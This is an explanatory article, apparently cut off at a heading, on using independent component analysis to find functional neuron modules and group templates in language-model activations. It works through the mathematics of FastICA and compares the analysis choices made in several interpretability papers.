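# Independent component analysis of neural network activations: functional modules, group templates and individual components

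## Components, modules and templates: the basic ideas

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for splitting mixed signals into parts that are as independent as possible. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced it in 1985, and since 1998 neuroscientists have used it on brain scans to find networks of regions that are active together. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, including language models. They record how active each neuron is while a model processes text, split the record into components, and treat the neurons with the largest weights in a component as a functional group.

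The main published study of this kind is *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025). They borrowed a second practice from brain imaging. They computed components from a pooled collection of data and used them as templates to compare with the components of individual members of that collection.

### The activation matrix

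Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream. In the notation of a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

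h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The MLP first expands its input to a longer list, often four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and finally compresses the result to the original length.

A "neuron" is one entry in one of these lists, and its activation is that entry's value at a given token. Studies differ in which list they use. Liu and colleagues recorded the compressed MLP outputs of all layers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 768 outputs each, which makes 9,216 neurons. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, recorded the expanded middle of the MLP instead. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) recorded the residual stream.

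How meaningful a single neuron is depends on where in the network activations are measured. In the expanded middle of the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so the entries are natural units of the computation. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The entries of the residual stream have no comparable status, because one could rotate the coordinate system and keep the same computation. The outputs that Liu and colleagues used in the main study come after the nonlinear step and go straight into the stream, so the argument for treating their entries as units is weaker than the word "neuron" suggests. The argument still has some support, since a few entries of the stream have unusually large values in practice.

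Whichever units are counted as neurons, the data form an activation matrix with one row for each token and one column for each neuron. Each cell holds the activation of that neuron at that token. Under the main study's definition of a neuron, running a 300-token text through GPT-2 gives a matrix of 300 rows and 9,216 columns. To pool several texts, researchers stack their matrices vertically. The columns line up because each one represents the same neuron in every text. The stacked matrix can have a very large number of rows. Liu and Han, for example, sampled one million token positions for each layer they analysed, and the model computed the activations at each position with the preceding text as context.

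### Why groups of neurons

One could study such a matrix column by column, collecting the tokens at which each neuron's activation is high and looking for what they have in common. Early interpretability researchers did this and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Barez and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour with respect to each of the concepts. A single label for a polysemantic neuron will be wrong much of the time.

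A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes far more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If it is true, ICA cannot give every feature its own component, because it returns at most as many components as the matrix has columns.

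In the main study, Liu and colleagues argue from neuroscience for studying neurons in groups. A biological neuron takes part in several networks, and its role depends on which others are active with it. They expected the same of artificial neurons and objected that earlier work had mostly looked at neurons one at a time. The pruning paper's argument is practical. Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it, and a procedure that ranks neurons individually may delete half of a group whose members only work together.

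These arguments are reasons to look for slightly different things. Polysemanticity is a reason to look for weighted combinations, in which every neuron may contribute to some degree. The comparison with the brain is a reason to look for a definite set of neurons that one can list and switch off, and the wish to prune is a stronger one. ICA produces weighted combinations, and a cut-off then turns them into sets.

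### The model in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and measures the blood oxygen level in each one every second or so. This level follows neural activity indirectly. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* gives the usual layout, in which the scan is a matrix X with one row per time point and one column per voxel, and ICA factors it as X = AS. Each row of S is a map of the brain that gives every voxel a weight. The matching column of A is a time course, which gives the strength of that map at each moment. This model assumes that the signal in a voxel is a sum of contributions from several networks.

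Some of these networks are well established. In *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009) ran ICA separately on scans of 36 people at rest and on a database of 7,342 activation images from published experiments with nearly 30,000 participants. They extracted 20 components from each dataset. Ten of the 20 maps from each dataset paired unambiguously with maps from the other, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.79 and a mean of 0.53. The pairs included visual, auditory and sensorimotor networks, and the default mode network, a set of regions whose activity tends to drop when a person takes up a demanding task. The remaining maps were artefacts or hard to interpret.

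Each row in the experiment database was a separate experiment rather than a point in time, so the "time course" of a network gave its strength in each experiment. ICA in this form does not depend on the order of the rows, so shuffling them leaves the maps unchanged. This makes the method easier to transfer to language models, where the rows are tokens and the distance from one token to the next is not a fixed length of time.

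Liu and colleagues state the transfer outright in the pruning paper, where they treat neuron signals as voxels. The full set of correspondences, as the main study uses them, is this:

| Brain imaging | Language model |
|---|---|
| Voxel | Neuron |
| Time point | Token |
| Blood-oxygen signal | Activation |
| Spatial map | Neuron map |
| Time course | Token course |
| Functional brain network | Module |
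| Subject | Text |

The analogy in the table holds better in some rows than in others. An activation is an exact reading of a quantity the model uses, whereas the fMRI signal is a delayed and blurred trace of what neurons do. Voxels have neighbours and a place in the anatomy, so a neuroscientist can reject a component that lies in a blood vessel or follows the edge of the skull, but the columns of an activation matrix have little more than a layer number. The analogy is weakest in the last row, which matches subjects with texts. Two subjects have different brains, which researchers must warp into a common space before their voxels correspond, while two texts pass through the same model. Running a hundred texts through GPT-2 is therefore more like scanning one person a hundred times, with a different text each time, than like scanning a hundred people.

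### The terms in a small example

Imagine a model with six neurons, A to F, and the text "The bill (40 euros)", which splits into six tokens. Suppose that ICA has returned two components. (Six neurons and six tokens are far too few for a real analysis.) Each component has a neuron map, the list of weights that say how strongly each neuron takes part in it:

| Neuron | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
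| A | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each component also has a token course, its strength at each successive token:

| Token | The | bill | ( | 40 | euros | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A component is the neuron map and the token course together. To get back the activation of a neuron at a token, multiply strength by weight for each component and add up the results:

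x_tj = Σ_k s_tk · a_jk,

where s_tk is the strength of component k at token t, and a_jk is the weight of neuron j in component k. Neuron B at the token "40" thus has an activation of 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.4. (Real analyses subtract averages first and leave a remainder that no component accounts for. The letters also vary between papers, and in the fMRI formula above S stands for the maps.)

From the token courses, a reader might guess that component 1 relates to amounts of money and component 2 to brackets. ICA returns only numbers, so these labels are the reader's interpretation. Neuron B would be hard to interpret on its own because it is active at "bill", at the opening bracket and most of all at "40". The decomposition accounts for this by giving B a share in both components.

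A module is the set of neurons whose values in a neuron map pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, component 1 gives the module {A, B} and component 2 gives {B, D, E}. Modules can overlap, as these do in B. They also depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.6 removes B from the second module, even though the model and data are the same. Liu and colleagues use the term "functional networks" for both their modules and the maps the modules come from.

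Suppose the two neuron maps came from a hundred pooled texts, the first of which was the one about the bill. A template is a component computed from the pooled data of a group and kept as a reference for later comparisons, so component 1 can serve as one. An analyst takes a text from outside the pool, a restaurant receipt, and runs ICA on that text alone. One of the resulting components has weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on A, B and C and almost no weight elsewhere. This is an individual component because it comes from a single text. At the threshold of 0.4, its module is {A, B, C}. The template's module is {A, B}, so the two modules share two neurons out of the three that belong to either. This ratio, two thirds, is the intersection over union (IoU), which Liu and colleagues used to decide whether an individual component resembles a template.

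In the example, as in the main study, the analyst computed the individual component afresh and only then compared it with the template. The template can instead guide the computation. *NeuroMark* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2020) derived templates of brain networks from the scans of 1,828 healthy people, then searched each new person's scans for components that were both independent of one another and close to the templates. Every person therefore gets a version of every template, which makes it easier to compare patients with healthy people, but the presence of a version is not evidence that the network would have appeared without guidance. A component computed afresh from a single text can fail to resemble any template, so a resemblance is stronger evidence than it would be in a guided search.

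### What the group can be

In fMRI research, "group" nearly always means several people. With language models, it can mean several texts, several runs of the algorithm or several models. A template that recurs across one of these groups may not recur across another.

In the main study, each set of templates comes from texts run through a single model. Liu and colleagues drew 100 texts at random from each of four datasets (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematical problems and computer code), stacked the activations, and obtained 10 templates. The individuals were 100 further texts, which they analysed one by one. They did this separately for GPT-2 and two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, to test whether the same sets of neurons are active together when the input changes. A good match between a template and an individual component is evidence of a stable pattern within that model,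 but it does not show whether another model contains anything similar.

Repeated runs on the same data test the reliability of the algorithm. ICA starts from a random point and improves its solution step by step, so two runs on an identical matrix can produce different components. The model and the texts stay fixed, and the runs serve as the individuals. Du and colleagues repeated each of their group analyses 100 times for this reason before they picked a solution. A component that appears in only a few of many runs is a doubtful candidate for a template, however interesting its neurons look. The pruning paper also has many runs, but each used a different batch of 40 texts, so differences between runs may come from the starting point or the texts, and the design cannot separate the two.

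When the group consists of different models, the question is whether networks with separate training histories develop similar components. Pooling is then much harder, because neuron 500 of one model has no counterpart in another, and the models may have different numbers of neurons. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether one model derives from another, ran ICA on each model separately, using the same 10 texts. It extracted 64 components from each model and compared how strongly the resulting modules were active from token to token. Each set of components therefore came from data pooled across texts, not across models. The researchers also argue against treating models as the equivalent of human subjects. People share an anatomy, whereas model families differ in architecture, training data and how they split text into tokens, so the researchers prefer to think of them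 as distinct "neural species". On that view, we should expect matching components between a model and its descendants, but have no particular reason to expect them between models of unrelated origin.

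## How independent component analysis separates mixed activations

If the neuron maps and token courses are known, multiplying and adding them gives the activations. ICA has to work in the opposite direction and recover both from the activations alone. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate the problem with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices without knowing where anyone stood. In a language model, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the components to the voices.

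### The model

For a single token, let x be the column of n neuron activations and s the column of m component strengths. The model is x = As, where A is an n × m table of weights whose k-th column is the neuron map of component k. Placing T tokens side by side gives

X = AS.

Here X is the transposed activation matrix, with one row for each neuron and one column for each token. Row k of S gives the value of component k at each token, called its token course.

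On its own, the equation has infinitely many solutions. For any invertible m × m matrix B, the pair AB and B⁻¹S fits the data exactly as well as A and S. ICA narrows the choice by requiring the rows of S, which are known as sources, to be statistically independent. Two sources are independent if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂), so that the strength of one at a given token carries no information about the strength of the other. (This version is temporal ICA; spatial ICA makes the neuron maps independent instead.)

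A model with two neurons and two sources is enough to show the procedure. At each token, each source is 0 with probability 0.9, and otherwise +√10 or −√10 with equal chance. Its mean is therefore 0 and its variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The neurons mix the sources as follows:

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

The true neuron maps are (2, 1) and (1, 2), but the analyst sees only x₁ and x₂.

### Centring and whitening

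The first step, centring, subtracts each neuron's mean activation. In the example the means are already 0.

Whitening then transforms the data so that the new variables are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Let C be the covariance matrix of the centred activations, and factor it as C = VDVᵀ, where the columns of V are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D holds its eigenvalues. The whitened data are

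z = D^(−1/2) Vᵀ x.

In the example, both neurons have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with a variance of 9, and along (1, −1), with a variance of 1. Whitening gives

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/(3√2) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

Apart from the rescaling, z₁ and z₂ are the principal components of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the perpendicular direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Here it has not separated the sources, since z₁ and z₂ each contain both in equal amounts. It also could not have found the true maps, because PCA always returns perpendicular directions and the maps are only 37 degrees apart.

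The variables z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. If z₁ is √5, exactly one source is active, so z₂ is either √5 or −√5. If z₁ is 0, z₂ is almost certainly also 0. Their correlation is still zero because the positive and negative cases cancel.

Whitening cannot remove the remaining dependence. Rotating the whitened data by any angle leaves the variables uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so covariance cannot be used to choose the angle. But whitening does reduce the number of unknowns, from the n² entries of an arbitrary n × n mixing matrix to the n(n − 1)/2 angles of a rotation in n dimensions, or a single angle in two dimensions. This is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem.

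With real activations, researchers usually keep only the leading principal components at this stage. Activations from a 300-token text vary in at most 299 directions after centring, far fewer than GPT-2's 9,216 neurons, and whitening the remaining directions would mean dividing by zero eigenvalues. Because components are selected by variance alone, this step can remove a weak but distinctive component before the search for independence begins.

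### Choosing the angle

ICA finds the angle by using a consequence of the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than the variables themselves are, so a direction that mixes several sources should look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source.

One measure of the distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 it is

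kurt(y) = E{y⁴} − 3(E{y²})²,

where E{ } stands for the average over tokens. A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. Distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails have positive values, and flat ones have negative values. Each source in the example has a fourth moment of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and so an excess kurtosis of 10 − 3 = 7.

Two rules make the rest of the calculation short. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. A projection at angle θ from the first source is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, so

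kurt(y) = 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle from the first source | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 7.0 |
| 15° | 1 | 6.1 |
| 30° | 1 | 4.4 |
| 45° | 1 | 3.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 7.0 |

The variance is the same at every angle, while the kurtosis peaks exactly where the projection equals one of the sources. The principal components lie at 45 degrees, the worst possible position, but only because the mixture in this example is symmetrical.

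There is also a more formal reason to look for non-Gaussian directions. Mutual information measures how far a set of variables is from independence, and it is 0 only when they are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja show that for uncorrelated variables y₁, …, y_m of unit variance,

I(y₁, …, y_m) = constant − Σ J(yᵢ).

The negentropy J(y) is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as y, minus the entropy of y. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so J is never negative, and it grows as y becomes less Gaussian. Once the data are white, making the components as independent as possible means maximizing their total negentropy.

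Negentropy is hard to compute, and kurtosis is a poor substitute when the data contain extreme values. In a sample of one million tokens, a single token 100 standard deviations from the mean adds about 100 to the kurtosis. Language models do have huge activations on a few tokens. A common solution is to replace the fourth power in kurtosis with a function G that grows more slowly, such as G(u) = log cosh u, and to measure how far the average of G(y) is from its value for a Gaussian.

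### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, searches for such directions in the whitened data. Let w be a vector of length 1, so that wᵀz is the projection of the data onto w, and let g be the derivative of G and g′ the derivative of g. To find one component:

1. Choose w at random.
2. Compute w⁺ = E{z g(wᵀz)} − E{g′(wᵀz)} w.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
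4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until w points along the same line as before.

Step 2 is an approximate form of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, and needs no step size. If kurtosis is the measure, then g(u) = u³, and the update cubes the share of each source in the projection. In the example, this cubes the tangent of the angle θ. A search that starts 30 degrees from the first source moves to 10.9 degrees, then 0.4, then 0.00002. A search that starts at 50 degrees ends at the second source.

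To extract several components, FastICA needs one vector for each and has to stop them from converging on the same source. It can find them one at a time, removing from each new vector its overlap with the earlier ones. Alternatively, it can update all of them together. It then stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix W and, after every update, makes them perpendicular by replacing W with

(WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W.

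Liu and colleagues describe this symmetric version, which gives no vector priority over the others. When the search ends, the token courses are S = WZ, where Z is the matrix of whitened data. Undoing the whitening gives the neuron maps, A = VD^(1/2)Wᵀ. In the example, this returns the original maps (2, 1) and (1, 2). The maps need not be perpendicular, because that constraint applies only in the whitened space.

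The search does not always converge when it is run on real activations. Liu and Han ran FastICA on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small with one million tokens per layer. Under the usual stopping rule, which requires every component to be stable, only 2 layers converged within the iteration limit. Scaling each token's activation vector to length 1 beforehand raised the number to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components were stable raised it to 10. However, scaling discards the overall size of the activations at each token. Components that never stabilised are just positions where the search happened to stop, so their neuron maps are less reliable.

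### What the mathematics guarantees

Suppose the activations are linear mixtures of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. Suppose also that there are no more sources than dimensions, and that no neuron map is a linear combination of the others. Then enough data determine every source and neuron map, except for their sign, scale and order.

ICA can separate all the sources in a mixture only if at most one of them is Gaussian. After whitening, a mixture of two independent Gaussian sources forms a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so no measure can identify the rotation that separates them. If a mixture also contains non-Gaussian sources, ICA can still recover those, but the Gaussian ones remain mixed with one another.

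Scale is undetermined because doubling a neuron map and halving its token course leaves their product unchanged. Analysts fix the scale by convention, usually by giving every token course a variance of 1. The sign is still undetermined, because the map (2, 1) with the course s₁ gives the same activations as (−2, −1) with the course −s₁. The order of the components is also arbitrary because the model is a sum. A decomposition into 10 components therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions.

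If an analyst runs ICA on two texts, the third component of one has no special relation to the third component of the other, even if the same ten patterns are present in both. The analyst therefore has to match components by comparing every one from the first text with every one from the second, allowing for reversed signs. Reversed signs can also change which neurons a cut-off puts in a module. A cut-off of 0.4 keeps two neurons from a map with the weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, but none from the same map with its signs reversed, unless the cut-off applies to absolute values. When Liu and Han interpret components, they deal with the sign by labelling the positive and negative sides separately.

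### Do activations meet the conditions?

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The distributions were close to Gaussian along 32,768 random directions per layer, but far from Gaussian along the ICA directions. This would be expected if activations were mixtures of many non-Gaussian sources, since a random direction blends many of them. However, ICA selects non-Gaussian directions whether or not its assumption of independent sources holds, so the result is not evidence that the sources are independent.

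The assumption that the components are independent is doubtful, because topics and grammatical patterns occur together in text. A passage about banks, for example, is more likely than others to mention investments and sums of money. When Liu and Han examined the word "bank" in a financial sentence, the strongest components in a late layer of GPT-2 Small included ones they had labelled "Department", "Investment" and "$". Whitening forces the token courses of such components to be uncorrelated over the whole sample, but they can still tend to be strong at the same tokens, as z₁ and z₂ do in the example.

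The limit on the number of sources may be a more serious problem, because superposition, if it is real, would violate it. Suppose three sources of the kind in the example have directions 60 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space. A projection at right angles to one source excludes it but leaves the other two mixed. The excess kurtosis in this arrangement is 3.5 at every angle, so it gives no basis for choosing a direction. Less symmetrical arrangements have kurtosis peaks, but these can be compromises between several features. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because they use dictionaries larger than the number of dimensions.

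ICA produces components even when its conditions are not met. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that these components are then the directions of projection pursuit, an older technique that looks for projections in which the data has an unusual distribution. They can still help describe a model, but they are not guaranteed to correspond to separate causes of its activations.

### Independence or sparsity?

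Neuroscientists have argued over a similar question about brain scans. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) claimed in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that FastICA and Infomax, the two most common ICA algorithms in fMRI research, succeed because brain maps are sparse, each involving only a small share of the voxels. They noted that there is no physical reason for the maps of different brain activities to be independent.

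Their simulations used an artificial brain of 100 × 100 voxels and two maps, each with a rectangular active region on a noisy background. They slid one rectangle to vary the overlap, which determined whether the maps were exactly independent. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the voxels, both algorithms failed on independent maps but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, which made the maps dependent. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5%, the algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

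Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges on a disk. They varied the overlap of the wedges in the same way and ran ICA either on the brain area that responded to the disk or on larger regions. Making the wedges independent improved the results little or not at all. In most cases the algorithms did better on larger regions, which had a larger share of inactive voxels. The researchers concluded that new methods for fMRI should aim for sparsity directly.

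Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the failures occurred because the standard settings of both algorithms suit distributions with one sharp peak, whereas the values in each map of the failed simulations had two peaks and an excess kurtosis near 0. They repeated the simulations with independent sources and added a case in which the active region was very large. The table gives their separation scores, where 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good. The ICA-EBM algorithm adapts to different distributions.

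| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

FastICA did best with the very large region, which was the least sparse of the four by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. FastICA's success varied with kurtosis. The more flexible algorithm separated the independent sources in every case.

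The reply gives the better account of the simulations, but its counterexample is less decisive than it looks. A source that is either on or off has an excess kurtosis of about 5.1 whether it is on 10% or 90% of the time. After centring, the two cases are mirror images, and ICA does not determine the sign of a source. FastICA easily detects a source that rarely departs from its usual state, whether that state is silence or activity. Whether to call a source that is usually active sparse depends on which value counts as zero, and Calhoun and colleagues show that the measure of sparsity changes with that choice. They also offered no new analysis of the wedge scans, so the finding that larger regions gave better results still stands, although rising kurtosis could also explain it.

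In language models, a search based on kurtosis most easily finds sources that are rarely active. A source like those in the worked example, active with probability p, has an excess kurtosis of 1/p − 3. This is 97 for a source active at one token in a hundred, but 0 for one active at a third of all tokens, which the search would miss. One component that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298, the value for such a source active at about one token in 300. A set of components from FastICA may therefore over-represent rare, specific patterns relative to what the model computes at most tokens.

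Later work on fMRI has combined independence with sparsity. In *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity*, Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Adalı (2016) add sparsity to the objective because complete independence can be too strict an assumption in practice. Their algorithm, SparseICA-EBM, lets the user set the weight given to each. In *Sparsity and Independence*, Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and colleagues used simulated scans to study how that balance affects accuracy and reproducibility.

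## From activation matrix to module: choices that shape the result

Two analysts can run the same texts through the same model and get different modules. Each has to decide which neurons to record, how to scale them, whether ICA should make the token courses or the neuron maps independent, how many components to extract, and which weights are large enough to count. These decisions arise whether the data come from an individual text or from a group of texts run through one model.

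### Independence across tokens or across neurons

ICA treats one side of the activation matrix as variables and the other as samples. With n neurons, T tokens and m components, there are two ways to set up X = AS:

| | X | A | S | What ICA makes independent | Where the neuron maps are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ICA | n × T | n × m | m × T | Token courses | Columns of A |
| Spatial ICA | T × n | T × m | m × n | Neuron maps | Rows of S |

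Both spatial and temporal ICA are used on brain scans. The fMRI layout described earlier is spatial, as in *Temporally constrained ICA with threshold and its application to fMRI data*. *Performance of Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis* transposes the data to get temporal ICA. *Applying Different Independent Component Analysis Algorithms and Support Vector Regression*, a study of sales forecasting, derives both from a single matrix factorisation, with temporal ICA rotating the patterns over time and spatial ICA rotating those over space. A third version, spatiotemporal ICA, trades off independence over time against independence over space.

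A model with 100 neurons is enough to show that the choice can change the modules. Suppose two sources have strengths s₁ and s₂ that are non-Gaussian and independent from token to token. Ten neurons respond only to the first source, ten only to the second, ten equally to both, and 70 to neither. Leaving aside centring and scale, the two versions return these weights:

| | Temporal map 1 | Temporal map 2 | Spatial map 1 | Spatial map 2 |
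|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, first source only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 neurons, both sources | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 neurons, second source only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 70 neurons, neither source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token course | s₁ | s₂ | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | (s₁ − s₂)/2 |

Temporal ICA finds the true maps. Spatial ICA cannot, because the true maps have a correlation of 0.375 across the neurons and whitening forces its maps to be uncorrelated. It returns the sum and difference of the true maps, with excess kurtoses of 0.6 and 2.0, because no other rotation gives a higher total kurtosis. Both pairs of components reproduce the activations exactly.

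With a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations from each map's mean, in either direction, temporal ICA gives two modules of 20 neurons each, with ten neurons in common. Spatial ICA gives one module of the ten shared neurons and another of the 20 neurons that each respond to only one source. The best match between a temporal and a spatial module has an IoU of only 0.5.

The example favours temporal ICA because its token courses are independent and its maps overlap. If two topics tend to occur together but involve unrelated sets of neurons, the assumption behind spatial ICA fits better. The shape of the matrix also matters, because temporal ICA estimates its averages over tokens and spatial ICA over neurons. A 300-token text in GPT-2 gives temporal ICA 300 samples and spatial ICA 9,216. A million tokens from a single layer of 768 neurons give temporal ICA a million samples and spatial ICA only 768.

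### One team, three conventions

Liu and colleagues have described the step from activations to modules in three different ways. In their main study, from February 2025, they apply FastICA and take the modules from the mixing matrix A. They write that each row of A is the pattern of one functional network, but their formula for A gives one column per component. With ten components, a row has only ten entries, too few to map 9,216 neurons, while a column has one entry per neuron. This is probably a slip of wording, and the rows would be right if the software stored the matrix transposed. Since the maps are in A, the neurons are the variables, and the method is temporal ICA.

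In their August 2025 pruning paper, Liu and colleagues switched to CanICA, a spatial ICA method from brain imaging, and took the modules from the rows of S. One sentence earlier, they assign the networks to the columns of A, which is correct only for temporal ICA. They later describe a source matrix with one row per network and one column per neuron, which fits spatial ICA.

The algebra in *FNF*, from January 2026, is harder to repair. Liu and colleagues whiten the activations into a T × m matrix Z, then write Z = SAᵀ, where S is T × m and A is n × m. The product SAᵀ has n columns, so it can equal Z only if there are as many components as neurons. Replacing Z with the original activations would make the shapes match.

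A second disagreement would remain, between the researchers' description and their equations. They call their components spatially independent, but their whitening makes the columns of Z uncorrelated across tokens, and rotating those columns to make them independent is temporal ICA. The modules are spatial if the researchers ran a standard CanICA program, in which case the equations misdescribe them, and temporal if they programmed the equations. Only the code that produced the results can show which they did. All three papers point to the same code repository, LLM_ACTIVATION.

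### Which neurons to record

The three papers also differ in most of their other settings, as does *ICA Lens* (June 2026) by Liu and Han:

| | Main study | Pruning paper | *FNF* | *ICA Lens* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording site | MLP output | Gate and up projections | Block output | Residual stream |
| Layers in one analysis | All | One | One | One |
| Scaling before whitening | None described | Each neuron | None described | Each token |
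| Data in one analysis | 100 texts (templates) | 40 texts | 10 texts | 1 million tokens |
| Components | 10 for templates | 128 | 64 | Up to one per dimension |
| Threshold | Value not given | Value not given | Value not given | None; keeps signed weights |

With so many differences, a contrast between the results of any two studies is hard to trace to a single choice.

The output of a transformer block is the residual stream after that block, so *FNF* and *ICA Lens* record the same kind of data under different names. A component found in the residual stream at layer 8 may come from an earlier layer, because the stream accumulates what every layer adds. The MLP output contains only what one MLP adds. Liu and Han propose fitting ICA to such additions as a next step, to find out what each layer changes.

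Newer MLPs expand their input into two intermediate lists, the gate and up projections. The model applies a nonlinear function to each gate entry and multiplies the result by the matching up entry. Deleting a neuron removes both entries, so these projections are a suitable site for pruning.

Software can also change the recording site without the analyst noticing. For the last layer of GPT-2, the standard library returns the stream after a final normalisation step. Liu and Han used the block's raw output instead, to keep the last layer comparable with the others.

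Combining all the layers in one matrix, as in the main study, allows a module to span several layers. But the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, from about 85 million entries for GPT-2's 9,216 neurons to about 13 billion for ChatGLM3-6B's 114,688. In the pruning paper, Liu and colleagues give this size as their reason for working layer by layer, noting that brain studies rarely exceed 100,000 voxels. They expect some modules to span several layers and accept that their procedure cannot find them.

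### Scaling neurons or scaling tokens

In temporal ICA, the token courses are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The weight of neuron j in component k is therefore the covariance between the neuron and the token course, which can be written as

a_jk = r_jk · σ_j,

where r_jk is their correlation and σ_j is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. Take one neuron with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 with the component, and another with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their weights are 3 and 0.9. A threshold of 2 keeps the first neuron and drops the second, although the second follows the component far more closely.

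Converting each neuron's activations to z-scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) makes every σ_j equal to 1, so the weights become plain correlations. The pruning paper does this to help ICA pick out neurons that are active at the same time. But it also makes a nearly silent neuron count as much as any other, even though its small fluctuations may have no meaningful effect on the model.

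In the main study, Liu and colleagues observed that most neurons in their modules lie in the deeper layers, and they took this as a sign of stronger functional connectivity there. However, they do not describe scaling individual neurons. If deeper MLPs have larger outputs, the same pattern would appear even if correlations were equal throughout the model.

Scaling tokens deals with a different problem, the extremely large activations at a few tokens, often the first in a text. If one token in a sample of 10,000 has an activation vector 100 times as long as usual, it adds 10,000 times as much to the covariance matrix as a typical token, or about half of the total. It also inflates excess kurtosis, which *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) uses to measure how large a model's outliers are. A direction that only separates a few outlier tokens from the rest can therefore look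 like an excellent component.

Z-scoring does not stop a single token from dominating, because a spike in a neuron's activation is still a spike after rescaling. Liu and Han prevent this by scaling each token's vector to length 1, which they call row normalisation.

The lost information about length may matter little in the residual stream. In the transformers that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes, each block normalises the stream before reading it, so the vector's size is "close to free in the forward direction". Row normalisation resembles what the next layer does anyway. It still loses some information, because a block's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, and scaling hides which vectors were long. The argument applies only to the stream. The next layer does not normalise an MLP output on its own, so the length of that output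 determines how much it changes the stream.

### How many components

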